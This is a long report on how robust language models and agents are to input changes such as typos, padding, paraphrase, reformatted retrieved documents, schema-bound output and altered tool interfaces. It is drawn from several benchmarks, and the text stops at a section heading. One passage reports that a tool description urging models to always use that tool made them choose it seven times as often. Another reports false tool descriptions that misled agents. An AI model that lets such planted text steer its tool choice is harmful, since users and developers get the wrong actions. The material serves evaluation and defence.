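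In long documents, the distance between the instructions and the relevant text can affect accuracy. *MGAL* (2026) tested models on filling gaps in a long text with sentences chosen from a set. When the researchers moved the block containing the instructions and options, accuracy improved for gaps near the block and fell for those further away. The shop can therefore probably move its 60-word limit above or below the returns rule without much effect, but putting either instruction thousands of words from the relevant text is riskier.

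### A right answer that the next program can't read

The format of the output also matters. Like the payment software that needs the word "APPROVED", the shop's routing software may need an exact form, such as a JSON object with a field called "team". It couldn't use the reply "This message belongs to Refunds", even if Refunds was the right team.

| | Software can read the output | Software can't read the output |
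|---|---|---|
| Right team | The message reaches Refunds | Routing stops despite the right decision |
| Wrong team | The message goes to Delivery and nobody notices | Routing stops before the mistake has any effect |

An unreadable answer is easier to detect than a wrong one, but it can still break the application. The software may crash, leave the customer waiting, or query the model again, which adds delay and expense.

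Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. Each prompt included a schema, a formal description of the required fields and their limits. A program checked every output. If an output failed, the program returned the error message and let the model try again, up to three times. Verma checked only whether the output met the rules, not whether the content was correct.

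The failure rate per attempt was 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 4.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, 21.4% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The most common fault was putting the JSON inside a code fence, the triple backticks that make text display as code on a web page. A strict JSON reader rejects the whole output because of them. All 475 of Haiku's first attempts failed this way.

Removing the fences is easy, but it fixed only 48% of the fenced outputs. Most of the others also contained a text that was too long. The error message reported only the invalid JSON, so the model received no message about the length limit until a later attempt. With retries, 948 of 973 runs finished, but Haiku needed an average of 9.4 attempts per completed run, instead of the three it would have needed without failures.

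Some failures result more from the application's rules than from the model. In one set of tests, 18 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 28 failures were texts that exceeded a length limit, usually by a small amount. When Verma checked the same outputs against looser limits, the failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%. A longer text is a real failure if the limit exists because a database field holds only 250 characters, but if someone chose 250 arbitrarily, raising the limit is the better fix.

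The parser's tolerance also matters. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a simple parser could read 3 of 20 outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, while a more tolerant one could read all 20. But a tolerant parser can't recover missing text. *templar* (2026) describes a tool for radiology reports that removed code fences before parsing the output of locally run models. It still couldn't parse 28% of 409 outputs, mostly because they were cut off.

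The prompt template can change how often these failures occur. Haiku put code fences around 25% of its outputs when the prompt included worked examples, compared with 49% without them. Verma treats this comparison as exploratory because the groups differed in size and the questions weren't matched.

Many providers also offer a structured-output mode, which enforces a schema while the model writes. In *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025), models using such a mode, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced no unreadable JSON in sets of 30 attempts. Verma points out that these modes support different rules and can't enforce every check an application might need, such as whether two fields agree.

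Valid output can also contain wrong information. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) had 21 models extract facts from articles, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4's output matched the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of the values exactly matched the expected ones. The scoring was strict, so "United States" counted as wrong when the expected nationality was "American".

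## Which perturbations do most damage when tested side by side?

If synonyms lower scores by seven points in one experiment and typos lower them by three in another, synonyms aren't necessarily more harmful, because the models, questions and scoring also differ. A fair comparison tests the same models on the same items with several kinds of change. Three teams have recently made such comparisons. The most harmful change was damaged words in one, a reordered prompt template in another, and paraphrases in the third.

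### Multiple-choice questions

Romanou and colleagues assembled Brittlebench from existing benchmarks. The main results in its October 2026 revision cover six sets of multiple-choice questions, on academic subjects, science at two levels, mathematics, logic and common misconceptions. Eight models answered the questions in their original form and under 15 perturbations, in four groups:

- six word-level edits: typos, missing function words, merged words, split words, spaces around punctuation, and runs of extra spaces
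- three kinds of padding: five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt
- three kinds of added context: a persona, an emotional phrase, or an explanatory restatement
- three paraphrases by GPT-4o: one changes words, one changes sentence structure, and one follows no set rule

The table shows the accuracy drop, in points, for the most damaging edit in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks. The prompts contained no worked examples, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

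| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | None |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | None |

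Word-level edits hurt every model by a similar amount, while the effect of padding ranged from under one point to more than 21. All three paraphrases raised the accuracy of the two Llama 3.1 models.

The most damaging word-level edit differs between models. Claude lost 6.49 points to runs of spaces, 4.56 to missing function words and 4.28 to typos. To make those runs, the program adds one to ten spaces after about one character in ten, which few customers would ever do. Spaces around punctuation, a more believable slip, lowered Claude's score by only 0.19 points. GPT-5 lost the most to typos, 9.32 points, but at a setting that gave every word a 50% chance of a typo. Both models' largest losses are closer to the effect of random corruption than to that of hurried typing.

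Of the types of padding, quotation marks reduce accuracy most, though the loss may come more from the form of the answers than from their content. When the prompt included worked examples, quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The program accepted only a letter inside a pair of answer tags, and the model probably often failed to produce them.

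GPT-5's results are also odd because it lost at least 3.5 points under each of the 12 edits that went beyond padding, even the spaces around punctuation that barely affected Claude. Such uniform losses may have a common cause, perhaps in how the researchers ran the model. Its accuracy on the original questions (74.0%) was also below that of the small Qwen3 4B (75.7%), so these results reflect a cheap setting rather than GPT-5 at its best.

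The ranking of the groups is more certain for Claude than for GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues repeatedly resampled the six benchmarks to see how much the averages depend on which benchmarks they chose. Claude's 95% interval runs from 4.2 to 10.1 points for word-level edits and from 0 to 1.5 for paraphrases, so word-level edits clearly do more damage. Padding and added context are too close to rank. For GPT-5, the intervals for all four groups overlap. Each prompt was run only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point also mean little.

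Romanou and colleagues found that the ranking of the six open-weight models changed in 63% of cases, counting those where only two neighbouring models swapped places. Quotation marks and line breaks changed the ranking most, with average rank correlations of 0.67 and 0.63, compared with 0.82 for typos. Typos lowered all six models' scores by similar amounts, which left the ranking largely intact, while quotation marks lowered some scores much more than others. On average, Qwen3 8B scored higher than Qwen3 4B on the original questions (78.5% to 75.7%) but lower with quotation marks (62.0% to 68.5%). The commercial models weren't part of this ranking test.

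### When the model writes code

Romanou and colleagues also tested two of the open-weight models on programming problems from HumanEval. Word-level edits cut Llama 3.3 70B's success rate from 47.6% to 1.8%, and Qwen3 32B's from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied the errors into their programs. One model wrote "numbe r" for "number", so the program couldn't run even though its logic was right.

This example suggests that the edits changed the code in the prompt as well as the problem description. If so, they changed the task, since a program needs exact names. The team checked only the multiple-choice questions to see whether the edits preserved the meaning. The near-total collapse therefore isn't a fair measure of the effect of a programmer's misspellings in an ordinary English request.

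The perturbations ranked differently by damage on mathematics problems. Padding lowered Qwen3 32B's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by 44.6 points, while word-level edits lowered it by 14.9. Llama 3.3 70B lost less than five points with either change and gained almost 12 from added context. The most damaging change depends on the task and the model, even within one benchmark suite.

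### More noise, and several changes at once

The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B fell fairly steadily as Romanou and colleagues increased the number of typos. Extra spaces and line breaks at the ends of the prompt had little effect however many there were, but quotation marks did more damage as their number grew.

*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French text with three kinds of perturbation, each at a low and a high intensity. At the high intensity, keyboard typos did the most damage to all six models, with accuracy losses of 0.89 to 4.02 points. However, Gemma 3 27B lost less accuracy to heavy typos than to light ones.

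Real messages often combine several problems, as when a customer writes in a second language, makes typos and pastes in text with stray line breaks. Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of perturbations to MMLU questions and gave them to Qwen3 8B. Some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, and a second perturbation rarely undid the harm of the first. The order of the perturbations also mattered. For example, adding typos and then splitting the words produces a different text from splitting first. The result shows that damage can compound, but it covers only one small model that was already very sensitive to quotation marks, so the typical damage may be smaller.

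Adding up the separate effects is one way to tell whether a combination is worse than expected. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) describes a suitable design, with four versions of each prompt: standard American English, second-language English, typos, and both together. The extra loss, called the interaction, is:

interaction = loss from both − (loss from the first + loss from the second)

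If second-language phrasing lowers the score by 3 points, typos lower it by 4 and both together lower it by 10, the interaction accounts for 3 of the 10 points. A team that tested each change alone would expect a drop of only 7.

Combinations of instructions can have the same effect. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) combined a required format, a persona and a sense of urgency. For GPT-4o mini, each constraint alone either helped or made almost no difference, but the combination scored 12.2 points below what the separate effects would predict. The average shortfall was smaller for GPT-4o, and the two GPT-4.1 models showed none. A required format and a persona are ordinary parts of a template, so a developer who tests them one at a time could miss a problem that appears only in the finished prompt.

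### Business tasks

Bogavelli and colleagues tested 11 models on the kind of work ServiceNow does instead of on exam questions. They used GPT 4.1 to write 420 IT problems, such as a file that won't synchronise. From each problem, it then generated a support case, a chat transcript, a question with reference documents, and a request. The 11 models had to summarise the case and the chat, answer the question from the documents, and fill in a form with details from the request.

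The team ran everything five times. The table shows how many points the robustness score dropped in each category from the repeat-run baseline of 94.32. The score falls whether quality improves or declines. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores, each using the baseline for the models it covers.

| Category | What changes | All 11 models | Without three unstable models | GPT 5.2 alone |
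|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The order of the template's parts, documents or list items | 17.99 | 15.59 | 2.05 |
| Other languages | The whole prompt and the answer are in another language | 15.14 | 16.09 | 4.21 |
| Mixed languages | An English template, with case details and answer in different languages | 12.26 | 13.19 | 2.71 |
| Output format | JSON, YAML, XML, HTML or Markdown instead of free text | 10.28 | 10.24 | 2.02 |
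| General edits | Spelling, spacing, punctuation, casing, tone and paraphrase | 8.81 | 8.78 | 2.59 |

Position ranks first partly because three models' scores varied widely between runs. Over the five runs, the standard deviation of the position score was 20.9 points for GPT OSS 120B, 18.9 for GPT OSS 20B and 9.5 for Gemma 3 12B. It was below 0.7 for each of the other eight models. Four runs at about 82 and one at about 36 would produce roughly the figures for GPT OSS 120B, so a single bad run may account for much of its loss. Without these three models, other languages rank first by a narrow margin.

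GPT 5.2's scores vary little, lying between 89.06 and 91.25 in every category. Position, the most damaging category on average, is nearly the least damaging for this model. GPT 5.2 scored lowest on other languages, as did the other three commercial models in the test, all from OpenAI, although GPT 4.1's score for position was practically the same. For a shop that uses one of these models, messages from Spanish-speaking customers are probably a bigger risk than the order of its template.

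The category averages for format seem to give little weight to severe failures in single formats. Gemma 3 12B never produced valid XML, a text format that marks each field with tags, and Ministral 3 8B scored 96 with Markdown but 58 with YAML, another format for structured data. Mistral Small 3.2's five format scores average 75.2, but its reported category score is 85.3, almost exactly its average without XML. If every format counted equally and Gemma's failure counted as zero, the average fall would be about 13 points instead of 10, and format changes would do more damage than mixed languages.

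GPT 4.1 wrote the benchmark's test material, judged the answers to three of the four tasks, and was also one of the 11 models tested, coming second. Favouritism in the judging is a smaller problem here than in an ordinary contest, because the score compares a model's answer with another answer from the same model. The test material is a greater concern. Text written by GPT 4.1 may be easier for OpenAI's models to handle, and it is probably tidier than real support tickets. Nearly all of it is also about IT, so the results may not carry over to medicine or law.

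### What the language tests measure

In the test of other languages, the researchers translated both the template and the case. When a customer writes to the online shop in Spanish, the shop's template stays in English, so the mixed-language test is a closer match. Its prompts keep the template in English, give the case details in one of nine languages, and request the answer in any of the nine. The average covers all these combinations, so the shop would need to look separately at the results for Spanish messages with Spanish answers.

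Language experts checked the translated templates, but no one checked the model translations of the case details and chats. If a translation changes a date or a product name, a different answer may be correct. Comparing answers in two languages may also be harder for the judge than comparing two answers in English. Some of the 15-point fall could therefore come from the test itself.

Bogavelli and colleagues call Japanese the hardest language based on its quality delta. This is the share of answers with changed content whose quality also changed. It averaged 44.32% for Japanese, 44.31% for Dutch and 40.01% for French, so the languages hardly differ. The measure also doesn't account for how often the content changed. GPT 5.2 had the highest quality delta in every language but still scored high, because relatively few of its answers changed in content. Besides English, the benchmark covers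 only Japanese and six European languages, so it provides no evidence on Chinese, Hindi or Arabic.

### When a summary changes without getting much worse

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, compared how typos, synonyms and paraphrases in news articles and medical papers affect models' summaries of them. They tested three older and mostly small models (BART, Flan-T5 and Mistral 7B), training each in three ways meant to make it more robust.

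Paraphrasing changed the meaning of the summaries most in all 12 combinations of model, dataset and training method, but a changed summary isn't necessarily worse. The results for BART on news articles, with an established training method called SMART, illustrate this using two measures. The first is how much the new summary differs from the model's original one, where 0 means no difference. The second is the relative loss of word overlap with a reference summary.

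| Change to the article | Difference from the original summary | Loss of overlap with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and missing words | 0.06 | 0.1% |
| Synonyms | 0.07 | 0.1% |
| Paraphrase | 0.42 | 1.8% |

Paraphrasing the article changed this model's summaries considerably but hardly reduced their quality, at least as measured by word overlap. Summaries often borrow phrases from the article, so rewording the article also rewords the summary. Mistral 7B did worse on paraphrased medical papers, losing between 9% and 24% of its overlap, depending on the training method.

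The study is weak evidence about ordinary typos, because its typo condition also deletes words. All the models it tested had robustness training, so its figures don't show how a model without it would behave.

### Why the orders differ

The results of Brittlebench (Romanou and colleagues) and the ServiceNow test (Bogavelli and colleagues) conflict less than they seem to. ServiceNow's mildest category, general edits, includes both typos and paraphrases. In Brittlebench, typos belong to the most damaging group for Claude and paraphrases to the least damaging. The two studies also test different changes. Brittlebench doesn't include translation, reordered instructions or a new output format, so none of these could have ranked first there. The ServiceNow test doesn't include putting quotation marks around the prompt.

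Romanou and colleagues also report the worst edit in each group, while the ServiceNow figures are averages. The choice matters because the word-level group has six edits and each of the others has three, which gives it more chances to contain a very bad one. Averaging the edits in each group changes the order for some models:

| Model and group | Worst edit | Average of all edits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, word-level | 7.5 | 2.5 |
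| Qwen3 32B, padding | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5, word-level | 9.3 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5, paraphrase | 5.7 | 5.0 |

On average, padding harms Qwen3 32B more than word-level edits do, and GPT-5 is almost as sensitive to paraphrases as to damaged words. Claude's ranking of perturbations is more stable, and word-level edits do the most damage by either method.

The measured effect of a perturbation also depends on the kind of answer. On a multiple-choice question, a paraphrase has an effect only if the model picks another letter. A summary can gain or lose a name, a date or a step in the repair, and any of these can change the ServiceNow score. A perturbation that ranks high in the ServiceNow test therefore makes answers less predictable, but not necessarily wrong. The ranking was different again in the grading test by Deng and colleagues, where synonyms did the most damage and paraphrases did almost none.

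There is also no common scale of severity, so nobody can say whether adding five quotation marks at each end of a prompt is a milder change than putting typos in half its words. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) proposes testing each kind of change at increasing levels, which would at least show the level at which each starts to do damage. To compare them fairly, a tester would also need to know which levels occur in real use.

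### Do larger models and more reasoning help?

Larger models are often more robust than smaller ones from the same family, but size alone doesn't predict robustness well. In the ServiceNow test, the overall score rose from 84.4 for GPT 5 Nano to 88.6 for GPT 5 Mini and 91.0 for GPT 5.2. But Ministral 3 scored 89.4 and Llama 3.1 scored 69.5, though both have 8 billion parameters. Ministral 3 also beat the much larger GPT OSS 120B by 2.1 points, although GPT OSS 120B's score varied by more than that between runs.

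In Brittlebench, model size helped more against some changes than others. Padding lowered Llama 3.1 70B's performance about half as much as Llama 3.1 8B's, but it lowered Qwen3 8B's more than twice as much as Qwen3 4B's. Losses from word-level changes differed by less than three points across all eight models. *LANTERN* (2026), which tested small models, also found that robustness depended on both the model and the dataset. On one set of reasoning problems, typos lowered Phi-4's performance by almost 10%, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B improved slightly.

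Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without step-by-step reasoning on inputs with typos, missing function words and extra spaces, and found that the reasoning helped only a little.

| | Original questions | Perturbed questions | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 |

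Reasoning reduced the drop in accuracy by 0.41 points, or about 15%. But it also lowered the error rate on the original questions, from 8.00% to 6.98%. With or without reasoning, the perturbations increased the number of errors by roughly a third. So reasoning made Claude more accurate in general, but not much better at coping with damaged text.

The 2.79-point drop is also well below the average of about 5.1 points for the same three edits in the main results. The reasoning comparison excludes unreadable answers, which may explain part of the gap. The two analyses may also weight the benchmarks differently.

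Romanou and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only when the perturbation doesn't damage the reasoning. GPT-5 rated Claude's reasoning about two points lower out of 100 on the perturbed questions, and correct answers tended to come with better-rated reasoning. But GPT-5's prompt included the correct answer, so it may have given lower ratings to reasoning that led to a wrong answer, even though it was instructed to ignore whether Claude was right.

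Reasoning can even make the loss larger. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), keyboard typos lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 14.7 points with reasoning switched on, 1.6 times as much as with it off. Its accuracy on clean text was almost the same in both modes. In the same study, swapping neighbouring letters lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 13 points on mathematics problems, but hardly at all on yes-or-no questions about a passage. This may be because a calculation can depend on every word, while a passage often repeats the same clue.

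The two large benchmarks can't show how much reasoning protects current applications. Bogavelli and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting for every model that had one, and Romanou and colleagues did the same for GPT-5. The newest commercial model in either test is GPT 5.2, from December 2025. Newer models may well lose less performance, but the result for GPT-5.4 suggests that a higher reasoning setting may not fix the problem.

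## What changes when the model reads retrieved documents or uses tools?

An application with retrieval-augmented generation searches for documents related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. In a tool-using agent, the model can call other software, such as an order database. It reads each result and chooses its next action, often many times before finishing the task. If the shop's chat did both, it would read a lot of text that neither the customer nor the developer wrote. The changes in this table are invented, and none of them should affect the answer.

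| Text | Who writes it | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved policy page | A colleague or another company | The page arrives as HTML instead of plain text |
| Tool name and description | The tool's supplier | "get_order" becomes "fetch_purchase" |
| Tool result | The supplier's software | "3 March" becomes "2026-03-03" |
| Error message | The supplier's server | "Timed out" becomes "No response" |
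| Record of earlier steps | The model itself | A summary replaces the full text |

Suppliers can change how an application must call a tool without changing what the tool does. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) treats this as a separate problem because it can affect an application that is already running.

### The same document in another form

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, tested the effect of changing a retrieved document's form while keeping its content. They varied the document's style, source (who or what wrote the text), sentence order, format, and metadata such as a date or a web link.

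The researchers took 1,000 factual questions and retrieved 100 Wikipedia passages for each. A program or a language model then altered the passages. Another model call checked that the old and new versions implied each other, and the researchers discarded passages in which the wording of the correct answer had changed. A response counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer.

For each change, they counted the flips in each direction. Their robustness rate is the share of answers that didn't flip. The table shows the flips, as a percentage of cases, for two small open-weight models. It covers passages that contain the answer, and questions that the model could also answer from memory.

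| Change to the passage | Llama 3.1 8B, right to wrong | Llama 3.1 8B, wrong to right | Mistral 7B, right to wrong | Mistral 7B, wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler wording | 7.8 | 9.2 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| More complex wording | 6.0 | 8.4 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Paraphrase by a larger model | 5.9 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| Sentences shuffled | 3.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| JSON | 7.0 | 4.7 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| HTML | 11.9 | 3.7 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
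| Markdown | 2.3 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Older timestamp added | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

HTML did the most harm, lowering Llama's accuracy from 63.9% to 55.8% and Mistral's from 70.8% to 65.2%. Simpler wording changed even more answers, but slightly more of them went from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Markdown helped Llama and made little difference to Mistral.

The instructions may explain part of the HTML result. The models had to copy a short answer from the document or reply that there was none. HTML also lowered accuracy on passages that didn't contain the answer, where the models could be right only by answering from memory. Perhaps the markup made both models more likely to report that the document had no answer.

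Yang and colleagues didn't measure how much answers vary when the same input is run again, but the timestamp results give a rough idea. Adding a timestamp changed the correctness of only 4% to 5% of answers, so chance probably doesn't explain the 13% to 17% that changed with HTML or simpler wording. Crude scoring doesn't seem to explain those changes either. On a second set of questions, with pages from a web search, an LLM judge and the text-matching program gave robustness rates within four points of each other.

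About 85% of the retrieved passages didn't contain the answer. With these passages, the models nearly always answered wrong both before and after the change, which counts as robust. An average over all passages would therefore have hidden most of the problem.

The researchers also tested larger models on difficult cases, in which both small models had changed their answers. GPT-4o's robustness rate was 89% when the passage contained a Twitter link. DeepSeek V3 scored between 93.6% and 96.5% on the five features. DeepSeek R1, which reasons before answering, scored between 83.3% and 87.5%, which suggests that reasoning doesn't reliably prevent these changes. Because the cases are harder than ordinary documents, these figures don't estimate how often answers change in a real application.

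### What the training gained

Yang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B in two ways on more than 30,000 examples from cases where a change of form had changed the answer. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to give the correct answer with both versions of the passage, and direct preference optimization taught it to prefer the correct answer to a wrong one.

| Feature | Difficult Wikipedia cases, before | After preference training | Web pages, before | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
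|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 10.0 | 96.5 | 87.5 | 88.5 | 94.5 |
| Source | 15.5 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 91.5 | 94.5 |
| Sentence order | 20.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 95.0 | 97.3 |
| Format | 24.0 | 98.0 | 90.8 | 96.3 | 95.8 |
| Metadata | 94.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 99.0 | 98.0 |

The model started at only 10%, before the jump to 96.5%, because the researchers had picked cases that it failed. The results on web pages are a better guide to what a developer could expect. On those pages, preference training raised the robustness rate by one to seven points, and fine-tuning slightly lowered it for one feature. Consistently wrong answers still count as robust in these figures.

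### Do reworded requests or failed tools do more harm?

The two most direct comparisons for agents give opposite answers. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on 165 general assistant tasks, which involve browsing and handling files, and 26 customer service tasks at an airline. The researchers made three kinds of change:

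- five paraphrases of each task, written by GPT-4o
- technical faults, such as a failed call or login, with a probability of 20%
- a changed environment, with different names and formats in the tools' interfaces

Rabanser and colleagues divided the accuracy after each change by the original accuracy and capped the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy fell from 80% to 72% would score 0.9. Most models scored close to 1 after faults and interface changes. Scores after paraphrasing varied much more between models, although the newest models did somewhat better. The researchers find it counterintuitive that agents cope with real technical failures but not with a rephrased request.

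*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse. It gave 21 models 199 requests that each needed a tool call, and applied 22 changes based on problems that developers had reported or researchers had documented. Most models were small, and only OpenAI's o4-mini was commercial. The table shows how many points accuracy fell.

| Change | Typical drop | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Typos or paraphrases in the request, paraphrased tool descriptions | Under 5 | 4.9 |
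| An extra tool with the same name or a similar function | 10 to 20 | 15.7 |
| An error message after the first call | About 30 | 27.6 |
| Misleading tool names, descriptions or response times | About 40 | 32.6 |

The margin of error for o4-mini is about seven points, so its loss from typos and paraphrases could be zero. Larger models weren't reliably better. The 32-billion-parameter version of one tool-calling model lost 39.6 points to errors, compared with 29.6 for the version with 8 billion.

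The two teams tested failure in very different ways. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the first call always failed and the model had one more turn to recover. In the other study, agents encountered faults only some of the time and could try again during a longer task. That study also used mostly stronger models, and its requests contained more that a paraphrase could disrupt than a request for a single call does.

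The scoring in *AgentRobustBench* also overstates the harm from tool errors. A model earned credit only if it called the correct tool again. But after a message that access is denied, repeating the call is often pointless, and telling the user about the problem may be the best response. For one of the small models, 47% of failures after an error were text replies instead of a second call, and some of those replies would be appropriate.

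If a current model can retry, rewording the task is probably a bigger risk than an occasional failed call. Failed calls matter more when the application allows only one attempt. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), as summarised by Zhou and colleagues, also found that rephrasing requests and changing the set of tools lowered performance by 13% to 19%. Many of the errors were mismatched values in the calls.

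### Renamed tools and unreliable results

A third study, *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026), separates changes to the tool from changes to what the tool returns. It tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, on 16 simulated tools.

| What the researchers changed | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.9% |
| Tool names, descriptions, or the distinction between similar tools | 91.8% |
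| The user's request | 77.3% |
| The state of the running tool, such as a timeout or partial result | 68.8% |
| The content of the tool's output | 45.5% |

The success rate was about 93% with either new names or vaguer descriptions. Making similar tools harder to tell apart lowered it to about 90%, as calculated from the published averages. These losses may be easy to fix. GPT-5.4 mini completed 21 of 30 tasks with changed interfaces, and all 30 when the prompt listed clear alternative names beside the new ones.

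The lower rows don't measure robustness in the strict sense, because some of the altered requests left out information or contradicted themselves, and some of the altered outputs lacked the evidence the model needed. With evidence removed, the models succeeded in only 14.2% of cases. But a person who checked 60 such cases could recover at least part of the answer in only 68.3% of them, and in only 35% of the most heavily altered ones, so no model could be expected to succeed in every case.

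Several problems can also occur in the same task. Zheng and colleagues combined pairs of changes at medium strength, and average success fell to 44.8%, compared with 62.1% for the more harmful change alone. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) proposes testing reworded tasks and technical faults together for the same reason. It also judges the agent by the final state of the system, which for the shop would mean checking whether the right refund exists, however the agent issued it.

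There is much less evidence on the order of fields in a tool's schema. Tran's catalogue includes reordering the fields, and explains that this leaves the set of valid outputs the same but can alter the grammar that a structured-output mode builds from the schema. Tran doesn't report how models respond. Rabanser and colleagues reorder fields as one of their changes to the environment, but don't separate the effect from that of new names and formats.

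### A wrong description gives no warning

An agent chooses tools largely by their descriptions, so small additions to a description can have a large effect. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) gave models two tools that did the same thing. When one tool's description also said that it was the most effective and that models should use it whenever possible, GPT-4.1 and Qwen 2.5 7B chose that tool more than seven times as often as the other. Either choice was fine in that experiment, but the same preference could lead a model to choose the wrong tool in an application where the tools are similar but not identical.

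*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 25 professional tasks, in areas such as banking and law, and 25 tasks that involve several software applications. It removed needed information, added irrelevant information or inserted errors. Average scores fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on the professional tasks and from 25.0 to 18.4 on the others. On the professional tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol lost about five points and Claude Opus 5 about 13. Each set had only 25 original tasks, with one run per task, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is more robust than another.

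The researchers compared different edits to the tools given to one model, Tencent's Hunyuan 3. Rewriting a tool's description lowered the success rate by 21.1 points, while adding a fake tool or removing a real one lowered it by about five. One rewritten description falsely claimed that a file reader could open only certain file types. Rewritten descriptions plausibly do more harm because a false description, unlike a missing tool, doesn't soon cause a visible error. But the test had only 19 tasks, so the 21.1 points are a net loss of four tasks and the five points are a net loss of one.

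Xu and colleagues also read the records of 30 runs, covering 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek V4 Flash failed after a change although it had completed the original task. In 27 runs, the model never remarked that anything might be wrong. In 13 runs, its first mistake was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps. Because the researchers selected only failures, these runs can't show how often agents notice bad input and recover.

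### How small losses add up

An agent needs many steps to go right, so a perturbation that hardly matters in one call can matter a great deal over a whole task. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance that all N succeed is:

P(all succeed) = p^N

Suppose a perturbation lowers the success of each step from 99% to 97%.

| Steps | Task success at 99% per step | Task success at 97% per step |
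|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% |
| 10 | 90% | 74% |
| 20 | 82% | 54% |
| 50 | 61% | 22% |

A loss of two points per step becomes a loss of about 27 points over a 20-step task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) presents this formula only as a baseline, because real agents violate its assumptions in two ways.

Errors at different steps aren't independent. Suppose the perturbation makes the agent misunderstand a tool in 3% of tasks, and it then gets every step of those tasks wrong. Each step still succeeds 97% of the time on average, but 97% of tasks succeed too, rather than the 54% expected if errors were independent. A perturbation also may not affect every step. For example, a typo in the customer's message may matter only when the agent first works out what the customer wants.

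Second, agents can notice and repair errors. If r is the share of errors that the agent repairs before they do any harm, the chance of success becomes:

P(task succeeds) = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^N

If the agent repairs half of its errors, the success rate over 20 steps falls from about 90% to 74%. If it repairs nine in ten, the rate falls only from 98% to 94%. To predict how a perturbation will affect a long task, a team therefore needs to know how often the agent repairs its errors as well as how often it makes them.

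This version is still too simple, because an error that the agent doesn't repair can make the next one more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* ran the same tasks repeatedly and found that after an agent made an unusual tool call, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examined failed tasks by hand and estimated that earlier errors had led to later ones in roughly 20% of failures on general assistant tasks, 33% on simulated shopping and 48% on simulated household tasks. The paper acknowledges that whether a given step was wrong is partly a matter of opinion.

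Recovery can also use more tokens. When Hunyuan 3 succeeded despite a perturbation, it used 73% more on average, but a few very long runs accounted for the increase, and the typical successful run used about as many as before. Some errors can't be undone by the time the agent notices them. If the shop's agent misreads an order and refunds the wrong customer, checking the order again won't bring the money back.

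## What do the people who build these applications report?

Benchmarks measure how much a change to the input harms a model's answers, but not how much trouble it causes in a running application. The people who build applications should know more about that, though none of the interview studies and surveys discussed here asked them to rank typos, paraphrases, formatting and other changes. We can only infer their priorities from the failures they describe and the tests they run.

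Developers' reports will also tend to miss failures that appear only when someone compares two versions of the same request, because a customer types one version and sees one answer. If the shop's chat wrongly refuses a refund because of a misspelt word, neither the customer nor the developer who reads the complaint can know that the correct spelling would have worked.

### How teams test their applications

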